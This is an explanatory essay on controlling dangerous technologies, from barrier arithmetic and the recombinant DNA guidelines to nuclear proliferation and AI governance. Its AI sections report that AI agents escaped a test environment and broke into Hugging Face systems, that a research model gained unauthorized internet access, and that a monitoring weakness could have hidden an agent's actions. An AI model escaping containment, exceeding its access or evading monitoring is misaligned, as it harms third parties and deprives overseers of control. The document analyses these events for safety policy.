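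Even strong controls weaken over time, so it makes sense to value denial for the delay it provides and to decide how to use that delay. Early planners of Soviet containment assumed that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away, so they expected the United States to keep its monopoly for most of the period in which it hoped to wear down Soviet power, but the monopoly lasted four years. A government in that position would do better to decide at the outset what it must finish before the rival catches up, whether a defence, an agreement or a safer version of the technology, and to plan on the shortest credible forecast. It should also have someone estimate the rival's progress without assuming that the controls work. The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld would have made such an estimate possible in 1947.

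## Making a technology less dangerous in anyone's hands

Keeping a technology from a rival doesn't make the owner's own copies any safer. During the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, an American bomb could still have gone off by accident. Hazard control puts barriers between a technology and the people it could hurt. A barrier can be a wall, a procedure, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, a weakness designed into the product, or a person with the authority to stop work. Some barriers make accidents less likely, while others, such as a stock of antibiotics, limit the harm after an accident.

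### Independent barriers and shared causes

Suppose that a laboratory keeps a dangerous microbe behind three barriers: a cabinet with a fan that draws air away from the worker, a second fan that keeps the room at low pressure, and an alarm that tells people to leave. Each fails once in every 100 times that the laboratory needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

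1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

A laboratory that needs its barriers 1,000 times a year would then expect a release about once in 1,000 years.

But all three run on electricity. If a power cut stops them together once in 1,000 demands, the chance of a joint failure is about

0.001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000, and the laboratory should expect a release about once a year. A fourth barrier on the same power supply would barely change this figure, whereas a battery that covered half of the power cuts would almost halve it.

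Engineers call these common-cause failures, and ordinary testing tends to miss them. An inspector who tries each barrier separately 1,000 times will see about ten failures of each, but can't tell from that count that one of the ten would also have disabled the other two barriers. A badly trained crew or a manager who tells everyone to hurry can also be a common cause, since either can weaken every barrier in the building at once.

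### Recombinant DNA, from moratorium to routine

Molecular biologists had to design barriers for a hazard that nobody had measured. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, an American biochemist, was joining DNA from different sources, including a virus that carries tumour genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories use and that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned microbiologists' safety habits.

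By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it kept working. A year later, Cohen and Boyer joined Berg and eight others in publishing *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter that asked scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group asked for the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading, and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

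In *Doomsday*, Time compared the biologists' appeal for a moratorium with one from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany would not get it. The biologists, however, were trying to control a hazard rather than deny a rival the technology. The National Library of Medicine records that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested.

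The Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced the pause with graded rules. Berg and colleagues sorted experiments largely by where the DNA came from. DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, such as a ban on eating at the bench. DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals called for restricted entry and the safest bacteria available. For DNA from mammals and birds, the participants wanted low-pressure rooms and bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory, because this DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The participants called the rules interim because little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors.

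The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the conference's report into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding aerosols |
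| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that would probably not settle in a person's gut |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

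A dense culture of *E. coli* contains roughly a billion cells per millilitre. If a technician spilled one millilitre of an EK2 strain, about ten cells would survive. If ten litres went down the drain, about 100,000 would. This helps to explain why the Asilomar participants had put off experiments above that volume when the DNA could make something harmful. The biological barrier also complements the physical one, because a power cut or a careless technician can defeat a P3 room but doesn't make the bacteria any hardier.

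The guidelines were binding only on researchers funded by the NIH, which could enforce them by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

The first version was too strict and too hard to change. The NIH's director at the time, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months it clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted it had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. The NIH had also included no procedure for changing it. Lawsuits, public hearings and an environmental review then kept the rules practically frozen for two and a half years, while the science advanced.

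New guidelines took effect in January 1979, with a procedure for revising or even abolishing them. The NIH then relaxed them quickly. As Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, about 80% of studies used the K-12 strain. The NIH lowered the physical requirements for some of these studies in January 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. The NIH's advisory committee rejected that idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. They still apply, but the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in K-12 as exempt, except with DNA from the more dangerous groups of pathogens.

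This history shows that a research community can restrict itself before an accident and loosen the restrictions as it learns. The circumstances were favourable, because one agency paid for most of the work and researchers could test quite cheaply whether the bacteria would survive, which was the main worry. The hazard turned out to be small, so the history cannot show that the barriers would have held against a large one.

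### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The nuclear power industry built its main international safety institutions only after the Chernobyl disaster. On 26 April 1986, operators at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test at low power with several safety systems switched off. The reactor was unstable in that state, and inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly raise its power. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but the instructions at Chernobyl did not clearly warn operators of it. The reactor exploded and spread fallout over much of Europe.

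In May 1989, nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main tool is peer review. A team of experienced staff from other companies' plants, often in other countries, spends a few weeks at a plant, watches people work and tells the managers what the plant is doing badly. WANO keeps the results confidential, which encourages staff to be frank, but the public cannot check whether anyone acted on the advice. WANO also has no power to close a plant.

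Operators accept this because an accident at one plant harms the whole industry. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy shut its plants, although nothing had gone wrong at them. An operator therefore has a selfish reason to help a competitor run its reactors safely, even a competitor in a hostile state.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It covers only civilian power plants on land. Each member must keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Members must also report on their plants and answer one another's questions at regular review meetings. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, so it relies on embarrassment to get members to comply.

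Neither institution prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators and switchgear. Three reactor cores melted. The plant had spare generators in case one broke down, but a single flood could disable generators at several reactors at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the convention's requirements for plant design, but in 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration without legal force.

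It is hard to say how much safer peer review has made nuclear power, because national regulators and engineers were making changes at the same time. For example, engineers altered the fuel and control rods of the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and none has had a comparable accident since. These changes made the Soviet-designed reactors safer for everyone downwind, including people in countries that had spent four decades trying to keep technology from the Soviet Union.

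### Sverdlovsk and the effect of secrecy

In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered whether its guidelines should forbid the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons. Johnson reports that the committee decided this was unnecessary because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme, which had caused a fatal accident in 1979.

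In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from a military laboratory, the direction the wind blew on 2 April, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The researchers concluded that the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air, perhaps less than a gram, and that at least 66 people had died.

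Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had started the machinery without it. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, the immediate cause was a mistake that could happen in any factory.

Secrecy then undermined the safety inspection, the medical response and the treaty. No outsider had inspected the laboratory. The authorities did not tell residents that they might have inhaled spores, so doctors lost time in treating a disease that kills within days. The KGB also took away hospital records. The convention could not help because it has no agency for inspections and enforcement, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials repeated the story about meat, and the programme continued.

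The NIH guidelines and WANO both depend on people who are willing to show others what they are doing. A government that hides a programme because it is illegal cannot invite peer reviewers into it. Controlling the hazards of such a programme requires either inspectors with a right to enter or some way to keep it from getting the dangerous material.

### Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

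The secret laboratory at Sverdlovsk was badly run, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even good management cannot make some technologies safe. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant, in which several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time.

Perrow looked at two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex, but people there usually have time to correct a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected that small failures would sometimes combine into a large one. Complex systems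 need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need operators who follow orders exactly, and no organization can fully have both. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict recombinant DNA.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this view on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. A car from the command post stopped them on the runway. Alarms meant for safety had nearly sent nuclear-armed aircraft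 into the air. Sagan also found that people hid or explained away near misses to avoid blame, which kept their organizations from learning.

The opposing school, high-reliability theory, began with researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. A carrier's crew, whose average age is about 20, lands a jet every minute or so on a crowded, moving deck. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which anyone on deck, however junior, can stop a landing.

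Each theory is hard to refute. Perrow can attribute a clean record to luck, and his opponents can attribute an accident to a failure to follow good practice. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that each of 400 reactors has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident in any year. Almost every plant manager would finish a career without one, but there would be an accident somewhere about every 25 years.

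The aircraft carriers and control centres that impressed the Berkeley group had staff who understood their technology well and practised with it every day, and no competitor was about to overtake them. Their safety record is much weaker evidence that an organization without these advantages can operate safely, and AI companies lack all three.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing the risks of their most capable models. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to stronger protections once a model crosses one. This resembles the Asilomar rule that containment should match the estimated risk. The important difference is that the company that builds and sells the model usually also sets the thresholds and does most of the measuring, and it can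 change the thresholds later.

A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, if it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating, the first time it had rated a model so high. The rating requires stronger model safeguards, which are measures a developer builds around a model to stop harm. OpenAI can also restrict who uses a model. In November it released one only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

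In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse once customers have it. The company also requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to go further. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that training environments for frontier models no longer have access to the live internet, and that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In Perrow's terms, being able to stop a model this quickly loosens the coupling, provided that someone notices the trouble in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of new monitoring at about 20% of compute, the processing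 power that models run on, which is a constant burden for a company under pressure from competitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot project. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Members of a WANO team, by contrast, come from other nuclear operators, who run the same kind of plant and suffer if the one under review fails. The leading AI companies have no established equivalent.

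### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote much of this after its own accident. In July 2026, while it was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, its AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company developers use to share AI models. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July and brought in METR, Redwood and the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate.

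The company's longer report, published on 26 August, fits Sagan's account of how organizations miss warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI had several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, but it missed some and did not act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The engineers at Ignalina had also seen their problem three years before it mattered. The outside review could not fully examine the earlier warning signs because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

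OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, and it is supposed to hold even when security fails. But a badly aligned model is more likely to test its security restrictions, which makes security more likely to fail.

The earlier arithmetic also assumed that barriers fail only by chance. An AI agent working towards a goal can search for a gap by trying one route after another, which a microbe cannot do. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent that learns from its failures will do better. Developers therefore cannot treat a low failure rate in ordinary use as evidence that a barrier will hold against a capable model.

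In August OpenAI said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the halt it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed on 1 October. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October, according to The Straits Times, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

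These pauses were short and voluntary. OpenAI decided when to end them, and its competitors had no obligation to pause too. The biologists of 1974 also acted voluntarily, but they asked the whole field to stop, and an international conference settled the terms on which work resumed.

The hazard arose inside a leading American laboratory. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The incident did not depend on a foreign rival obtaining anything, so Hugging Face would have been just as exposed if the United States had stopped every advanced chip from reaching China. Denial can still be defended on the grounds that each foreign laboratory with a comparable model is one more place where such an accident could begin, but the same is true of each additional American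 laboratory.

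## Is the spread of a technology itself a hazard?

If each holder of a dangerous technology adds some risk of accident, theft or deliberate attack, a government can use a single policy to limit who holds it and control the hazard. This makes nonproliferation attractive, but the reasoning depends on how the holders' risks combine and on whether a new holder changes how existing holders behave.

### Adding up the risks

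Suppose that each holder has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, whether by accident, by losing the technology to a thief or by using it on purpose. The chance that one holder gets through one year safely is 1 − p. Over t years, n holders have nt such years to get through, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If p is 0.1% and t is 50 years, two holders have a joint risk of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. For nine holders, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, the joint risk is 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36%.

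Reducing each holder's risk works as well as reducing the number of holders. If nine holders each halved their own risk, the total risk would fall to about 20%, roughly the same as if the number of holders fell to four or five.

The formula assumes that all holders are equally dangerous and that their risks are independent, and neither is true in practice. Suppose there are eight careful holders with a yearly risk of 0.05% each and one reckless holder with a risk of 1%. Over 50 years their combined risk is about 50%. Disarming four of the careful holders would lower it only to 45%, while disarming the reckless one would lower it to 18%.

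Assuming that each holder's risk is independent works fairly well for accidents in storage bunkers but poorly for war, because states aim their weapons at each other. Two holders form one pair that could fight, and nine form 36, although many of those pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries could be much harder to manage than the Cold War was. But a new holder might make the others safer if its weapons deter them from using their own.

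### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that proliferation could make war less likely. He thought that wars come mostly from miscalculation. In 1914, Germany and France both hoped to win, although both believed their forces were quite evenly matched. Nuclear weapons make such mistakes difficult, because a government does not need to estimate the balance of forces to see that it could lose several cities. Waltz also expected new nuclear states to be more cautious than the old ones, since weak states have more to fear. He pointed out that it was NATO that planned to use nuclear weapons in battle if its conventional troops could not hold.

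Waltz told those who worried about unstable governments that such governments rarely manage the years of steady administration a nuclear programme requires. If a stable state built the bomb and then fell into civil war, he could not see whom the factions would aim it at. He considered a gradual spread of nuclear weapons better than none, because states would have time to learn to live with them. But he thought a rapid spread might be destabilizing, and he did not want the United States to hand out weapons.

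Scott Sagan, whose study of American nuclear near misses supported the theory of normal accidents, replied to Waltz in a 1994 article that he later revised as *More Will Be Worse*. He accepted that a rational state would be careful with nuclear weapons, but stressed that military organizations control the weapons and have routines, rivalries and interests of their own. Stable deterrence has three requirements. The first state to get the bomb must not attack its rival before the rival has one too. Both must then build forces that can survive a first strike, and neither may let a weapon go off by accident or without authorization. Waltz expected states to meet all three because doing so is clearly in their interest.

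Sagan doubted that armies would do so unless civilians firmly controlled them. Officers tend to see war as likely in the long run, which makes "better now than later" sound sensible. They also prefer offensive plans and leave the postwar world to politicians. In 1950 the US Air Force had to suspend the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for publicly advocating a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Sagan treated the United States as a hard test for his theory because its military was highly professional and under strong civilian control. If the problems appeared even there, he expected them to be worse in countries where soldiers run the government, or where a nervous government promotes officers for loyalty rather than competence.

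India and Pakistan have since become a test case for both theories. The pessimists do not claim that either country's leaders are irrational, according to a summary of Sagan's argument in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control*. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil and the two armies fought for about two months. Followers of Sagan and Waltz can each cite the conflict as support, since it broke out despite the weapons but stayed small.

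The wider record is also consistent with both sides. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, counts eight states that have built the bomb since the United States did, and no one has used one in war since 1945. The nuclear states have held these weapons for roughly 500 country-years. If p were 1%, the chance of such a record would be below one in 100, so a risk that high is unlikely. But the chance would be about 61% if p were 0.1%, and about 90% if it were 0.02%. The record therefore does very little to distinguish between those last two figures. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time.

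This criticism is slightly unfair to Waltz, who was also counting conventional wars. Suppose that two hostile states without nuclear weapons have a 2% chance each year of a war that would kill 500,000 people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If both acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of such a war falls to 0.2%, or 1,000 deaths a year, but they now also risk a nuclear war that would kill 20 million. The weapons save lives on average only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.045% a year. With these invented figures, Waltz would be right if that chance were 0.02% and wrong if it were 0.1%, and 500 country-years of experience are too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

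This uncertainty gives most people a reason for caution, since the larger disaster is also harder to recover from. Sagan also drew a conclusion about p rather than n. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warhead parts stored away from the missiles, and civilians in charge of them.

### American "inhibition" of allies and enemies

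American governments did not act on Waltz's case. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) describes a seven-decade American effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, using treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action against "friend and foe alike". In *To Stem the Tide* (2015), he writes that the United States threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with isolation or worse if they built the bomb, and offered them protection if they did not. It also worked with the Soviet Union to keep the bomb from other states, including American allies, and asked Moscow to join in attacking China's nuclear programme.

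Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from West Germany's case that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that its patron may also have to threaten to abandon it. When a country went ahead anyway, the United States tried to limit the consequences. A review of recent research, Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, describes how the United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested.

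The policy used the methods of nonproliferation, but it treated allies and enemies too similarly to count as denial in the sense of holding back a named rival. If Gavin is right about the motive, its main purpose was to preserve an American lead over everybody rather than to control a hazard. He accepts that American officials worried about nuclear attack, but thinks they cared most about their freedom to act around the world, which even a small nuclear state can restrict. He quotes an official of the George W. Bush administration: "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one." The United States meanwhile went on improving its own arsenal. If Sagan is right about new nuclear states, the policy also made the world safer, but as a by-product.

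How the United States acted when its aims conflicted is better evidence than what its officials said. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help against Moscow. President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, cites such exceptions to argue that Gavin makes American policy look more consistent than it was.

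Scholars also disagree about how far the policy explains the small number of nuclear states. Waltz noted that, by one estimate, more than forty countries could already make the bomb, but few had tried. He attributed this mainly to their own reluctance. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, give American pressure more credit, so they expect trouble as American power declines. Countries that buy American reactors have to accept American conditions, but the United States has supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia have supplied 19. In 2014 Vietnam refused to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, knowing that Japan and Russia would sell it reactors on easier terms.

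### The H5N1 papers and hazards in information

A state trying to limit nuclear weapons can watch for uranium and factories, but in biology the dangerous thing may be a few pages of text. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of the nearly 600 confirmed patients since 2003 had died. The researchers wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for in birds.

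In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Public health officials and scientists with a good reason to see the details would get them privately. But no system existed for deciding who qualified, and the countries with the most bird flu, which had the most use for the list of mutations, were mostly outside the United States and Europe. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help an attacker and that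 the mutations could be useful for surveillance.

The Dutch government also intervened, treating the sending of Fouchier's manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, as an export of dual-use technology that needed a licence under European rules. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence in April, and published in June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but a higher court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether export law covers a scientific paper.

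The Netherlands intended its rule to stop the spread of weapons, not to hold back American virology. The rule could work only before publication. After that, any reader with the right skills could acquire the technology, and no later measure could reduce the number of people able to do so. Even before publication, the results were not completely secret, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

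Other scientists worried less about terrorists reading the papers than about more laboratories repeating the work. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such experiments had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic by accident. At the higher rate, nine laboratories working for 50 years would together have a 36% risk of causing a pandemic, the same figure as for the nine holders above. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident was likely less than once in 33 billion years. Because these estimates of p differ by a factor of millions, multiplying by the number of laboratories cannot show whether the total risk is large or negligible.

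### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A recipe could also be easier to follow than those for H5N1. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and some of them would have done it.

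Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crime or make one another cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody.

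The cumulative formula shows why the last point matters. Suppose 100 million people can use a technology, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The joint risk is about 9.5% in a single year, the same as for the two nuclear states over 50 years. Screening out obvious criminals would help, but to be safe this way, a society would have to judge nearly everybody correctly.

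Bostrom considers other cases besides weapons that are easy to make. In one, powerful states have a strong incentive to strike first. In another, many people each do a small amount of damage that adds up, as with a worse form of global warming. In a third, a technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices until too late. Limiting the number of holders does little against this last danger, since even one careful holder might set it off.

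His possible remedies included slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But if the danger came from individuals, he thought only extremely effective policing could remove it. He described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He presented this as something a vulnerable world might need, and did not claim that the world is vulnerable or that anyone should build the system now.

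Critics reply that the remedy could be a catastrophe too. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued some years earlier that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no free neighbours to show its subjects a better life. A single government could also make a fatal mistake, with no other society left to avoid it. Others doubt the urn metaphor. People often find defences against a dangerous invention after it appears, such as a vaccine, a lock or a detector, so whether a ball is black depends partly on what society does next. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because a world that has drawn no black ball in several thousand years may be safe or may not have drawn for long enough.

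### Can AI be fenced off?

AI has made the argument practical. Someone who steals or downloads a capable model can copy it almost for free, and a model that could guide a novice through making a virus would come closer to Bostrom's easy weapon than anything before it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have therefore proposed keeping such models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft and building in safeguards against misuse. Rival states might well agree to keep these models from terrorists, as Washington and Moscow agreed on preventing new nuclear powers. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could coordinate against such misuse.

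Critics object that a general-purpose technology is too useful and too widely used to restrict in the way bombs can be. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), nuclear controls are essentially an export cartel, which needs a chokepoint such as plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no true equivalent. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear reactor can run without the enrichment or reprocessing that a bomb requires, so inspectors know what to look for. There is no similar dividing line between a model that helps to design medicines and one that helps to design a nerve agent. Users can also cheaply retrain an openly released model to remove its safeguards.

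The objection is strong against a permanent ban on spreading AI, but weaker against narrower limits. Klyman and Piliero themselves expect chip controls to limit who can build the most advanced models, because few countries can make the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of the lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. It is useful, for instance, to learn that a nuclear measure would fail for AI.

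AI Frontiers also argues that a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. This difference is a good reason to doubt that denying AI to rivals will decide a contest between states. It matters less for misuse, because a small improvement in a model may be enough to get a particular attacker past a particular obstacle. In June 2025, the article left open whether the danger that AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later reduced doubt about what models can do, at least in cyberattacks.

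### Falling costs and adaptation buffers

A second objection is that controls become harder to maintain over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that capable models could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she points out that while the most advanced models cost more to train each year, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Suppose the first model able to help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it is about $410,000, and after eight about $15,000. Controls that at first had to cover a handful of companies would then have to cover almost anyone with savings.

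Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

She distinguishes limits on the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any time, from limits on a fixed capability. Export controls can reduce the number of developers able to assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but they cannot stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to reproduce a dangerous capability a few years after it first appears.

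For misuse, Toner would therefore treat the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. Power companies could use the best models to repair their software, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment, improve the detection of outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of spread, since limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones. Such preparation reduces the damage from each attempt at misuse, and it also works against attackers whom export licensing would not have stopped.

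Toner still wants some limits on access, to lengthen the buffer. Suppose a new hacking capability will be widely available in 12 months and power companies need 18 months to protect themselves. They will be exposed for six months. Limits that delayed the capability's spread by four months would reduce the exposure to two months, and so would a forecast that let the companies start four months earlier. If the companies do nothing to prepare, the delay only postpones the attacks.

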